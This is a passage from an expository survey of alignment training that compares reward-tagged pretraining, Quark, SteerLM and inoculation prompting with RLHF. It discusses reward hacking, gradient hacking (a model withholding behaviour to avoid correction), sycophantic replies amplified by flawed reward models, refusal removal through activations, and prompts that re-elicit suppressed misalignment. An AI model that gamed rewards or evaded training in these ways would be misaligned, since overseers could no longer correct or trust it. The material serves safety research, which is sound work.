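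Minder, Moskvoretskii, Singhal and colleagues (2026) added first-person moral reflections, based on a written list of values, to 10 per cent of their pretraining documents. Half of those documents were harmful and half were harmless. Each reflection follows the special token that later marks the start of the assistant's turn in a chat. The model is trained to predict the reflection but not the token itself. By the time finetuning begins, it has learned what sort of text follows the assistant token.

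In early results with models of 1.7 billion parameters, the attack success rate averaged 1.7 per cent over five sets of adversarial requests. This was 63 per cent lower than for a model with ordinary pretraining and the same supervised finetuning, which implies a baseline of about 4.6 per cent. The gap is only about 3 percentage points because the finetuning had already produced most of the reduction in successful attacks. Removing harmful documents from the baseline's corpus didn't make it any safer, which is the third such result.

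When Minder and colleagues marked the assistant's turn with a different token in finetuning than in pretraining, the benefit disappeared and the model did slightly worse than the baseline. A model trained with GOOD tags depends on its tag in the same way. Developers therefore keep the benefit only if later training stages use the same symbol as pretraining.

To test whether the values carried over, the group removed every finetuning example that cited a particular article from their list. The model still cited that article in 4 to 41 per cent of its answers to questions designed to bring it up. The baseline, which had never seen the article, never cited it. The comparison therefore shows that the model remembered the article and connected it with the assistant, but not whether the model also acted on it.

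The reflections also made the model's refusals easier to disable. Someone with access to a model's internals can often do this by removing a single direction from its activations. The model with reflections was the most vulnerable of those tested, perhaps because its representation of right and wrong is concentrated in one place. The early results don't include benign finetuning or reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how well the reflections' effects would survive either.

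The group found a clear advantage in introducing reflections early. Reflections that appeared only in the last stage of pretraining made the model only slightly safer than the baseline. The full paper, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), reports that late reflections also led to worse choices in moral dilemmas, and that the advantage of an early start grew with the amount of pretraining. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their effect from text added at the very end. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues' articles described choices much like those in the test, which a model can learn quickly, whereas the reflections were meant to instil general values that the model would apply to requests it had never seen.

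## What each method can teach a model: direct comparisons and capability

The pretraining studies described so far have no RLHF baseline. Researchers have made direct comparisons by taking models pretrained on ordinary text and finetuning them either on labelled text or with RLHF, usually using proximal policy optimization (PPO). The main comparisons date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. The inventors of the labelling methods ran these comparisons and had a strong incentive to get the best results from their own method.

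### Labels on answers that already exist

The simplest design labels a fixed set of good and bad answers. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) also puts two answers to the same question into one training text. The word "Bad" comes before the poorer answer and "Good" before the better one, so the model has the first answer in its context while it learns to write the second. The two answers are often nearly identical, so the model could learn to copy the first. To discourage this, the researchers hid up to 5 per cent of the earlier tokens at random. They prompted the trained model with "Good".

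The Chain of Hindsight study finetuned open models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, on human comparisons of summaries, chat replies and answers to questions. Then 75 people compared the models' outputs with those of a model trained by RLHF using PPO. For summaries, they preferred Chain of Hindsight 45.3 per cent of the time and RLHF 30.8 per cent, and called the rest ties. For dialogue, the figures were 36.9 and 23.4 per cent. The advantage depended on model size, and the smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with supervised finetuning.

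The study also tested a plain version with one label and one answer, which is much closer to conditional training. This version scored lower than RLHF on the automatic tests. Human raters did not compare the two directly, but they compared each with Chain of Hindsight. They preferred Chain of Hindsight to plain labels by 12.7 points on summaries and 14.7 on dialogue, and to RLHF by 14.5 points on summaries and 13.5 on dialogue. Plain labels and RLHF performed about equally well in this indirect comparison.

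A label can also carry several scores. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a predictor on human ratings and used it to score chatbot replies from 0 to 9 on attributes such as helpfulness, toxicity and humour. The model learned to write each reply given its scores, and at test time they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0.

GPT-4 scored replies to 80 prompts. The 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model received 104.2 per cent of ChatGPT-3.5's total, while a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF received 94.2 per cent. This is weak evidence about the two methods because the base models differed. The same LLaMA model had scored 93.2 per cent with supervised finetuning alone, so RLHF had added only one percentage point. SteerLM's answers were also 60 per cent longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to score longer answers higher. Human raters preferred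 SteerLM too, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

A comparison within the study is more informative because it uses the same base model throughout. The 43-billion-parameter model scored 79.7 per cent of ChatGPT's total when finetuned on human-rated conversations without their ratings, and 96.2 per cent when the ratings were included as labels. The conversations contained both good and poor replies, and the labels let the developers prompt the model for good ones.

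Finetuning on labelled text can still move a model far from its starting point. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) ran its own version of SteerLM on dialogue and found that the resulting model drifted far from the supervised model, while DPO stayed close. The SteerLM model's text had very high perplexity, meaning that the language model used to evaluate it assigned it low probability. Perfect conditioning on a common label would only change how often a model produces each kind of text it already writes, so this drift probably comes from the finetuning data or from imperfect training.

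### Letting the model write new examples

A fixed dataset may contain few examples of what the developer wants. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Rewards-in-Context* when they asked for two qualities at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They wrote each reply's scores from two reward models, one per quality, into its prompt and finetuned Llama 2 7B on the replies. Most replies in the data had middling scores, and very few scored high on both qualities.

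The group therefore added a second stage, in which the model wrote 20,000 replies to prompts that asked for high scores, and the reward models scored the replies. The group discarded replies that fell below the 70th percentile on every score, then finetuned the model on the rest together with selected original data. The first stage alone gave good trade-offs between the two scores, and the second stage improved them.

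The finished model offered better trade-offs between the two scores than PPO and took about a tenth of the computing time, 153 GPU hours against 1,477. The PPO figure covers five separate models, one for each balance between the scores. A developer who wanted only one balance would need about 295 GPU hours with PPO, so the finished model would take about half as much computing time. The evaluation used the reward models' own scores, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred the replies.

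*Quark*, which predates the 2023 pretraining study, relies on new samples much more heavily. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, started with GPT-2 large and repeated three steps:

1. The model continues a set of prompts after the best tag, and a toxicity classifier scores the results, which go into a pool.
2. The program sorts the whole pool by score and divides it into five equal groups, each with its own tag.
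3. The model trains on text from all five groups with their tags, under a KL penalty that keeps it near the original model.

The sorting raises the standard as the model improves. A continuation that ranked in the top fifth at first may drop to the middle once the pool fills with cleaner text. In the 2023 pretraining study, by contrast, the threshold for GOOD stayed fixed.

Lu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless-looking prompts. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52.0 per cent of prompts. PPO reduced this to 4.4 per cent and *Quark* to 3.5 per cent. On story-writing prompts, which neither method had trained on, the figures were 4.8 per cent for PPO and 1.8 per cent for *Quark*. *Quark*'s text was also slightly more fluent. The classifier that graded these texts had also supplied the reward, so the human ratings are an important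 check. They report that people found *Quark* less toxic than every baseline, but their table shows a tie with PPO on the ordinary prompts, with each judged less toxic 12 per cent of the time. On the story prompts, *Quark* was judged less toxic 15 per cent of the time and PPO 8 per cent.

The most useful results for comparing tagging with RLHF come from variations on *Quark* itself, tested on a validation set:

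| Source of new text | Groups used in training | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety of three-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, after the best tag | All five | 3.5% | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| Original model | All five | 18.3% | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| Current model, after the best tag | Best only | 1.4% | 21.9 | 0.66 |

The second row is close to ordinary conditional training, since the text always comes from the same distribution and only the tags indicate the desired output. Replacing that text with the improving model's own samples cut the rate to about a fifth. Both used the same tags, so the difference comes from where the text was sampled. In the last row, training on the best text alone gave the cleanest model, but it became repetitive and less fluent, which is why the worse groups are worth keeping.

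Dong and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when SteerLM trained on its own newly scored replies. This single final round added only 0.5 points to its score against ChatGPT. One round gives less opportunity for improvement than *Quark*'s many rounds. SteerLM's data also contained plenty of good replies already, whereas *Quark* had to change GPT-2's default behavior.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out another weakness in the original SteerLM, which is that nothing in its training checks whether the model's replies deserve the scores requested. Its revised method, SteerLM 2.0, uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each reply ought to be:

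P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the reply and a the requested scores. The model writes ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts, and training corrects their probabilities. Suppose it writes two replies equally often when asked for top marks, but the formula makes the first three times as likely as the second. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 leaves +0.25 and −0.25, so the update makes the first reply more probable and the second less so. This is very close to an RLHF update, although the target is a conditional distribution.

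### Behaviour that is rare in the data

These results fit the formulas derived earlier. A hard tag limits how much more probable any one text can become, whereas RLHF with a weak enough penalty does not. Neither method can produce text that the base model gives zero probability. In practice, what a model learns depends on how often good behaviour appears and how many examples the model needs to learn it.

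If a mathematics problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right half the time, only one attempt in 1,024 will be entirely correct. A tag for the best 5 per cent of attempts could raise this success rate by a factor of 20 at most, to about 2 per cent. A tag reserved for correct solutions would do much better in theory, but a fixed set of 10,000 attempts would contain only about ten solutions with that tag.

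Reinforcement learning begins with the same ten correct solutions. If training on them raises the accuracy of each step from 50 to 60 per cent, the next 10,000 attempts contain about 60 correct solutions. At 70 per cent there would be about 280, and at 90 per cent about 3,500. With exploration, each improvement makes the next one easier to find, which is why training on the model's own attempts suits problems with answers that a program can check. (This is reinforcement learning but not RLHF.) But if each step succeeded one time in ten, only one attempt in ten billion would be correct, and reinforcement learning would have almost no correct solutions to reinforce.

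Tagging individual steps can avoid part of this problem. If a scorer could judge each line of a solution, it would tag half the lines in the data GOOD. A model prompted with GOOD before every line could then write ten correct steps in a row, even if no attempt in the data had done so. But the scorer would have to judge an argument line by line, which is usually far harder than checking a final answer.

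Following instructions raises a similar problem. Web text includes some questions with helpful answers, but much of it is something else, so a base model asked about a president may start writing about a gambling law. A toxicity tag would make that digression less toxic but wouldn't turn it into an answer. A helpfulness tag might select text from question-and-answer forums, but a deployed assistant also has to handle requests that nobody has posted there. SteerLM started with conversations, so its labels only had to separate good replies from poor ones.

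Korbak and colleagues expected tagging to be less sample-efficient than RLHF for building assistants, meaning that the model would learn less from each piece of scored text. In the 2023 study, the reward model scored an entire corpus, most of it nothing like a conversation with an assistant. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, every score was for a reply the model had just written to a user's request. The number of human judgements needn't differ, since both methods can use the same reward model. Tagging may have the advantage for a skill that the corpus demonstrates well, because the model learns from every token of a good example, while in basic RLHF it gets one score for a whole reply.

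*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces GOOD and BAD with 844 descriptions of the coming passage, to avoid pretraining again whenever another quality turns out to matter. These descriptions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activations into features people can interpret. A separate encoder processes the chosen features, and the text can't alter its output.

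Their 3-billion-parameter model was easier to steer than comparable open models steered by prompts or by altering activations, and its controls were harder to override with adversarial prompts. They did not compare it with RLHF on the same scores, so the gap left in 2023 remains. The features describe what a passage is like, so a developer who wanted correct proofs would probably still need a way to check them.

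### Labels that compare an action with expectations

The choice of label matters when a task has many steps. In 2025, for example, the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained policies on advantage labels, which record whether an action turned out better than a value estimate had predicted. When the robot acts, its input includes the label for better-than-expected actions.

Suppose a robot is folding a badly tangled shirt and is expected to succeed 20 per cent of the time. One pull flattens the cloth and raises the estimate to 60 per cent, but the robot later drops the shirt. A label based on the final outcome would mark the pull as bad, while an advantage label marks it as good. Training can then keep the pull and still reject the movement that dropped the shirt. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that calms an angry customer and then gives the wrong refund policy.

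The quality of these labels depends on the value estimate. If the estimate is too low, ordinary actions look good, and chance events between two estimates can still make a label wrong. New attempts by the robot provide evidence for correcting the estimate and better actions to imitate. *Quark* uses the same loop with a different label.

### Guidance

A developer can also strengthen a tag without any further training. Guidance, a technique best known from image generators, samples from

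p(x) · p(good | x)ʷ

rescaled to add up to 1. With w = 1 this is ordinary conditioning, and a larger w is meant to push harder towards good text.

For whole texts, the effect of raising p(good | x) to the power w depends on the kind of tag. With a hard tag, p(good | x) is always 0 or 1, so raising it to any positive power changes nothing. With the noisy tag that makes conditioning equal to RLHF, p(good | x) is an exponential of the score, so raising it to the power w is equivalent to dividing the strength of the KL penalty by w. In the example with four continuations, going from w = 1 to w = 2 would halve the penalty and raise the top-scoring continuation's share from 42 to 97 per cent.

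Language models write one token at a time, however, and partway through a text the final tag is still uncertain. With h for the text so far, guidance chooses the next token from

q(xₜ | h) ∝ p(xₜ | h) · p(good | h, xₜ)ʷ

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

q(xₜ | h) ∝ p(xₜ | h)¹⁻ʷ · p(xₜ | h, good)ʷ

so the developer needs no classifier. The model runs twice at each step, once with the tag and once without, and the program combines the two predictions. The 1 per cent of sentences left untagged in the 2023 study would give a model some practice at predicting without the tag.

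Suppose two opening words are equally common, and 90 per cent of texts that begin with the first pass the threshold, compared with 10 per cent of those that begin with the second. Ordinary conditioning picks the first word with probability 0.90. With w = 2, the odds become 0.81 to 0.01 and the probability rises to 0.99, so w has an effect here even though the tag is hard.

If the model predicts perfectly, raising w above 1 doesn't help. Every finished text already passes at w = 1, because the model gives zero probability to final tokens that would make it fail. A larger w only makes good texts with unusual openings rarer. Real models make mistakes, and after some openings a small mistake is more likely to end in a bad text. Guidance steers away from those openings, which can make the output safer but less varied. Training remains offline, but guidance can't supply a skill that the model hasn't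 learned.

### What repeated tagging gives up

Korbak and colleagues' conditional training is entirely offline, which they consider a safety advantage. *Quark*, the second stage of *Rewards-in-Context* and the last round of SteerLM lack this advantage because they train on text the model generates. Lu and colleagues call *Quark* an online reinforcement learning algorithm, so its better results than PPO are evidence that tags work well for updating a model, but not that tagging a fixed corpus can match RLHF.

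Repeated rounds of tagging and training also remove the protection that a hard tag gives against a mistaken score. In the earlier example of four continuations, the base model writes D, which has the highest score, 1 per cent of the time. A developer could tag the highest-scoring fifth of the model's output, train a new model to write only that fifth, and repeat the process.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
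| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After one round | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| After two rounds | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After three rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Each round can make a text at most five times as probable, so three rounds can make it up to 125 times as probable, which is enough to turn a rare continuation into the only one. If the reward model was right about D, the developer has found a good answer that the base model hardly ever gave, but otherwise the model now makes the same mistake every time.

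*Quark* changes the model more slowly than this because it keeps its old samples and trains on every group. It also has a KL penalty, but the penalty had little effect in the paper's tests. Without it, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation was 3.1 per cent instead of 3.5, and perplexity rose only from 12.7 to 13.3. A developer can keep the benefit of new samples and get some protection against a flawed score by limiting the number of rounds, or by having people check the top-scoring text before the model trains on it.

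## Distribution shift under tagging and under RLHF

Models often face distribution shift, a difference between the text they learned from and the text they have to work on. Tagging and RLHF are exposed to different kinds of shift. With tagging, the tags may be missing when the model runs, or new to the model when finetuning begins. A good tag may also be paired with a kind of prompt that seldom had one in the corpus. RLHF causes a shift because training changes the text that the reward model has to score. A model that learned bad behaviour in one context may also encounter a similar context later.

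| Shift | Effect on tagging | Effect on RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or new tags | Developers lose control of the output, or some ability for a while | None, since RLHF uses no reward tags |
| Rare pairing of tag and prompt | The model has little or no data on what to write | Milder, if training included such prompts |
| Drift of the model's own samples | None while the corpus is fixed | Scores become unreliable |
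| Return of a training context | Text learned under BAD can come back | Suppressed behaviour can come back |

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "My bus driver is a complete idiot. Write him a message from me." A good reply would be a firm but civil complaint. Each of these shifts can make the chatbot's reply worse in a different way.

### Missing and new tags

The user's message has no tags. If a company builds on a tagged model without knowing that it should add GOOD, the model has to predict the next sentence x from the untagged text h alone:

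p(x | h) = p(good | h) · p(x | good, h) + p(bad | h) · p(x | bad, h)

In the earlier example of an online quarrel, only one sentence in 1,000 was clean enough for a GOOD tag. If the bus message sets up a similar context and the prompt has no tag, 99.9 per cent of the model's replies come from what it learned about BAD text in quarrels. Without a tag, even a perfectly trained model is therefore no more civil than one with ordinary pretraining.

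Untagged text may also differ too much from what the model saw in training. Korbak and colleagues suspected this when leaving 1 per cent of sentences untagged brought their model slightly closer to GPT-3. To measure this distance, they put GOOD before each GPT-3 text and, for code, also between the lines. In prose, the second and later sentences therefore lacked the tags used in training.

A text of three sentences has two such gaps. A model trained with 1 per cent of sentences untagged should give each gap a probability of about 0.01, which adds 4.6 to the loss. A model trained only on tagged sentences might give each gap a probability of 0.0001, which would add 9.2. Neither penalty depends on how well the model has learned English. The slight improvement from including untagged sentences fits this explanation, but the paper reports no direct test, such as adding tags throughout GPT-3's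 prose to see whether the divergence falls.

When developers add tags during finetuning, only the tags are new to the model. In the 2023 finetuning runs, alignment and ability dropped for the first 100 million tokens. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, the model saw about four million tags in that time, about 200,000 of them GOOD. That seems like a lot of examples for learning two tags. The researchers also restarted the learning-rate schedule when finetuning began, which can disturb a trained model regardless of the text, so the tags may not explain the whole drop.

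An RLHF model does not depend on a reward tag in its prompt. But RLHF trained its behavior in a chat format, so that behavior may depend on the markers that separate speakers' turns.

### A good tag with a hostile prompt

Suppose the developer does include the tag and puts it after the user's message. The GOOD tag then conditions the model to write a clean sentence after an insult, but the corpus has few examples of that. The 2023 toxicity corpus had about 130 million sentences, assuming 25 tokens per sentence. If one in 10,000 of them set up an exchange like this one, and one in 1,000 of those was followed by a clean sentence, the model would have about 13 examples to learn from.

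The GOOD examples from a forum quarrel may not even be replies, because the sentences a toxicity classifier rates as least toxic are often lines like "Posted on Tuesday at 9:14". To write a polite complaint, the model has to combine what it learned about GOOD text from timetables and recipes with what it learned about angry people arguing. The training data hardly determines how to combine them, so one network may write a calm complaint and a different one may respond with an insult, though both fit the data about equally well.

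A corpus a thousand times larger would have 13,000 such examples. But more data would not help when GOOD comes before the prompt, as it did in Korbak and colleagues' attacks, because the tag then describes the attacker's own words. One of the strongest prompts against the tagged toxicity model was "You're so stupid, you", and hardly any ending would bring that sentence under the cutoff. Bayes' rule divides by p(good | h), which is practically zero here, so the training distribution barely determines the right continuation.

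The three strongest prompts the paper lists against the tagged model all break off mid-sentence, while the three strongest against the ordinary model are complete insults. Three prompts per model are very little evidence, but one would expect this pattern if the tagged model can return to civil text when a new sentence starts and has no civil way to finish an insult.

On the code style task, the strongest attack on the tagged model scored 0.71 violations per character, against 0.41 for the strongest attack on the ordinary model. The attack was a line of ten assignments without spaces, like A=1;B=2;C=3. The group scored the prompt and response together, so many of those violations were in the attacker's own prompt. As with the list of email addresses, the tag did not stop the model from continuing a strong pattern in the prompt.

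Even when the model follows the tag, the GOOD tag stands only for what the scorer measured. A toxicity classifier would pass a polite message falsely telling a bus company that one of its drivers had been drinking, or courteous instructions for fraud. This matters more for a chatbot than for a model that continues web pages, because users can ask a chatbot for harmful things that have civil answers.

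In their post, Korbak and colleagues expect a tagged model to behave predictably if its prompts stay close to the pretraining text. Developers can choose where to put the tag, but they can't ensure that users' prompts resemble web text.

RLHF can train a model directly on hostile prompts. If 1% of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts had been hostile, the model would have trained on 310 hostile prompts, with the reward model scoring its replies. A kind of hostility that nobody thought to include would still be a distribution shift, but developers who discover it can add it to the prompts without relabelling a corpus.

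### The shift that RLHF creates

In RLHF, the prompts can stay the same while the replies change, because the language model trains on its own samples. Korbak and colleagues call this auto-induced distribution shift. The reward model was fitted to replies from an earlier version of the language model.

Suppose developers fit a reward model to 33,000 pairs of replies. In one reply in 10,000, the chatbot takes the user's side completely, agreeing that the driver is an idiot and praising the user's patience. The reward model has therefore learned about such replies from roughly seven examples. Suppose it scores them 6 points higher than the rest. At the RLHF optimum with β = 1, their share rises from 0.01 to 3.9 per cent. With β = 2, which halves the KL penalty, it rises to 94 per cent, so nearly all the replies the reward model must score are of a kind it rarely saw in training.

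An error in the other direction would have done less damage. If the reward model had scored these replies 6 points too low, the chatbot would have stopped writing them, and users would have lost a reply they hardly ever got anyway. Training amplifies overestimates and makes underestimated replies disappear. A reward model whose errors cancel out on its own training data can therefore be far too generous, on average, to the replies that RLHF ends up producing. (Whether a model that exploits such errors has come to aim at reward is a separate question.)

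Developers can respond by collecting fresh comparisons. If raters compared 1,000 new pairs of replies from the model with the halved penalty, about 110 would pair a one-sided reply with a different kind, up from about seven in the original 33,000. That should be enough to correct a large error. The process then starts again, because the model will move towards whatever the new reward model overrates.

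A fixed corpus avoids this because its sentences stay the same whatever the tagged model learns to write. The scorer can still face text unlike its training data. Detoxify was trained mostly on short online comments, which is why the 2023 group split web documents into sentences before scoring them. But this mismatch doesn't grow during training, and developers can check for it beforehand by having people read a sample of the tagged sentences. Developers lose this advantage if they tag the model's own samples, as *Quark* does.

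### Training under an instruction to misbehave

After conditional training, a model can still produce bad text, and the BAD tag tends to elicit it. A reader of Korbak and colleagues' post suggested replacing half of the text tagged BAD with random noise, so that nobody could use the tag to get bad text. Another reader guessed that this would also harm the text the model produces under the GOOD tag. Because 95 per cent of sentences were tagged BAD, the noise would have taken up nearly half the corpus.

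Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea in finetuning. The developer takes examples that show both a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, adds an instruction to produce the unwanted one, trains the model on these modified examples, and then runs it without the instruction. Two groups published the method in October 2025 under the same title.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt. When tested without that instruction, the model almost never answered ordinary chat questions in Spanish, but it still often used capitals. In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary finetuning, the model spoke Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When the group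 added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model never spoke Spanish when tested without it.

One proposed explanation is that the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Suppose the training responses are in Spanish and in capitals, and the instruction asks only for Spanish. The model might give a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. Training directly pushes up that word's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and the instruction reduces that factor from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn those.

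Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on toxicity. They finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being persuasive and toxic. The replies averaged 0.362 on a harassment scale from 0 to 1. Four of the five inoculation instructions led to less harassment than ordinary finetuning followed by a request for respectful replies. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than "Write a harassing response".

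Tagging requires a score for every segment, while inoculation requires only a description of the bad behaviour. But the model must understand that description before training. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was a base model that didn't follow the instructions before training. A newly added BAD tag has the same problem, because it has no meaning to the model until the model has trained on it.

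### When the training context returns

Behaviour that a model learned under an instruction can come back. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when prompted to. On the Reddit task, the inoculated model instead wrote milder replies, even when told to be mean.

The behaviour can also return when nobody asks for it. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against the broad misalignment that comes from finetuning on insecure code, and found that a short system prompt about code could still bring it out. (Their introduction gives the prompt as "You write insecure code" and a later section as "You write secure code". The second would be the more surprising result.)

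Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same thing on three datasets. After inoculation, models looked aligned on standard questions. The misalignment came back under the original instruction, under harmless system prompts of a similar form, and even under prompts with the opposite meaning. If a developer had inoculated a chatbot with "You write rude messages", a bus company that gave it the system prompt "You write courteous messages" might get ruder messages than one that gave it no instruction.

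*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced internal activations closer to those of the inoculation context. Two sentences with the same form but opposite meanings can produce similar activations.

A model can learn to tie bad behaviour to a context even without an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues also finetuned GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 2.1 per cent, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. When a system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 43.3 per cent, and it was still 31.2 per cent with only 20 per cent insecure code. The code format had become an accidental BAD tag that developers would not know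 to block.

Later training on good behaviour doesn't reliably break the connection. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest chat. The models passed the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. This was supervised finetuning, but they note that MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 in a model that went through RLHF. A safety test that uses only ordinary chat prompts can miss the problem under either method.

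Training on the model's own samples, as RLHF does, may help somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation left less misalignment when the training answers came from the model itself, but some remained. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### A new symbol for the bad context

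Behaviour trained under a tag made of ordinary words can spread to other prompts, because so many of them resemble the tag. A new symbol avoids that resemblance. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested such a symbol in probably the closest experiment to a BAD tag in a large model. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about a special quarantine token, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. According to the documents, AI systems may misbehave in the context that the token names, and behave normally everywhere else.

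The group then trained the model to chat and finetuned it on about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives risky advice on money, medicine or extreme sports. The system prompt stated that the model was in the quarantine context. The group tested the model without the token and compared it with one that had the same system prompts but had not been trained on the documents.

| Model | Risky advice on new questions | Average over six broader tests of misalignment |
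|---|---|---|
| With the documents | 21% | 17% |
| Same system prompts, no documents | 49% | 41% |

The comparison bears on a disagreement about why inoculation works. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, whatever it means. In this comparison, the prompt did not help until the model had learned what the token meant. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues also found that irrelevant instructions worked badly or not at all. A fixed prompt may contribute in some settings, but meaning seems to matter more.

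Inoculation in plain English led to less risky advice than the quarantine token did, and about the same amount of broader misalignment. The results also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. System prompts that resembled those used in finetuning raised misalignment even without the token, presumably because the model had also tied the risky advice to the words around the token. Developers can stop the model from generating the token, as the 2023 group did with BAD, but blocking it has no effect on those other words.

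*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the trigger by using clean examples as a contrast. It adds the fixed instruction to examples with the unwanted behaviour, and gives the clean examples a mixture, in roughly equal parts, of neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behaviour and direct negations of the instruction. The model therefore sees many prompts that resemble the instruction but are followed by good behaviour.

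A reward-tagged corpus has some of this contrast because GOOD and BAD sentences appear side by side in the same documents throughout pretraining. That may separate the two modes better than an instruction added in finetuning, although the 2023 experiments didn't test for this kind of leakage. The contrast is weakest where bad text has little clean text around it, as in a quarrel. There the angry words predict an insult almost as well as the BAD tag does, so the user's message about the bus driver could still lead the model to produce an insult even if a developer deletes BAD from the vocabulary.

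## Does training on tagged text teach a model to pursue reward?

Errors in a reward model can distort what an RLHF model writes, and training on reward may also teach the model to seek high scores in ways nobody intended. In their post on the 2023 experiments, Korbak and colleagues argue that tagging carries less of the second risk because the loss measures prediction error and the reward only determines the tags. The corpus is also fixed, so the model can't change what it trains on. The objective covers only the text at hand, which may make long-term goals less likely. They also expect a tagged model to exploit a flawed reward model less and to produce more varied output.

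Conditional pretraining uses a prediction loss and a fixed corpus, but it is not established that either makes the model safer. Researchers have measured the variety of model outputs in several studies, most of which did not include a tagged model. The evidence on exploitation is indirect, and the claim about long-term goals is conjecture. Korbak and colleagues ask readers to treat their conclusions as hypotheses.

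### Prediction error as the loss

In the travel note, the sentence that insults the driver has a BAD tag, and training makes the insult more probable after that tag. A model that wrote high-scoring text whatever the tag would predict this sentence badly and so have a higher loss. About 95 per cent of the sentences in the toxicity corpus had a BAD tag, so the model trained mostly on text that had missed the threshold. The size of the score hardly matters. If the classifier had given the sentence about the bus a toxicity of 0.0001 instead of 0.0004, the tag and the training would have been the same. In RLHF, training favours a reply more strongly when its score is higher.

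The model still has to learn what scores highly, including the scorer's mistakes, in order to predict sentences tagged GOOD. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that conditional training produces models that "can generalize to obtaining high rewards". A model trained this way therefore has the knowledge that a reward-seeking system would need, but its training doesn't favor using that knowledge when the prompt doesn't call for it.

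Learning to predict text can also teach a model goal-directed behaviour. The web is full of fundraising letters and sales pitches whose words were chosen for effect, and a model predicts such text better if it can work out what the author wants. Some people even write to satisfy a scorer, for example by wording abuse so that it gets past a forum's filter. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is written to satisfy a scorer and always gets a GOOD tag. If the tag covers 5 per cent of the corpus, these sentences make up 2 per cent of GOOD text, so a model prompted with GOOD imitates their authors 20 times as often as it would without the tag. Prompting with the tag therefore favours text that someone wrote in order to score well, even though the reward never enters the loss.

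### A fixed corpus

In RLHF, the model's current behaviour affects which behaviours training can correct. Suppose a network gives each possible reply a raw score, from which it computes the reply's probability p. Leaving out the KL penalty, a training step changes that raw score on average in proportion to

RLHF: p · (r − r̄)

Prediction: q − p

where r is the reply's reward, r̄ is the model's average reward, and q is the reply's share of the training text in that context.

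Suppose only one in a million of the chatbot's replies tells a user frankly that their poem is ordinary, although raters would score such replies 1 point above average. RLHF then pushes towards frankness with a strength of 0.000001. If 1 per cent of the replies tagged GOOD in a corpus are frank, training the model to predict that corpus pushes towards frankness with a strength of 0.01, or 10,000 times as much. An RLHF run that sampled 31,000 replies would have only a 3 per cent chance of producing a frank reply to reinforce.

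A model that understood its own training could keep reinforcement learning from changing a behaviour by never showing it. Researchers call this gradient hacking, and Korbak and colleagues list it among the risks that offline training reduces. When the training text is fixed, withholding a behaviour that the text contains only makes the correction larger. Supervised finetuning has the same advantage, so it isn't specific to tags. The 2023 experiments didn't test the claim, and a model with 124 million parameters could hardly attempt gradient hacking. A fixed corpus also doesn't guarantee that a model which predicts well in training will behave well on unfamiliar prompts.

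The corpus is also fixed only during a single training run. People publish model-written text, and later corpora include it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that words common in ChatGPT's output have become far more frequent in academic papers. A developer who tags a recent web crawl therefore trains the new model partly on the output of earlier models, some of which were trained with RLHF.

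### Long-term goals

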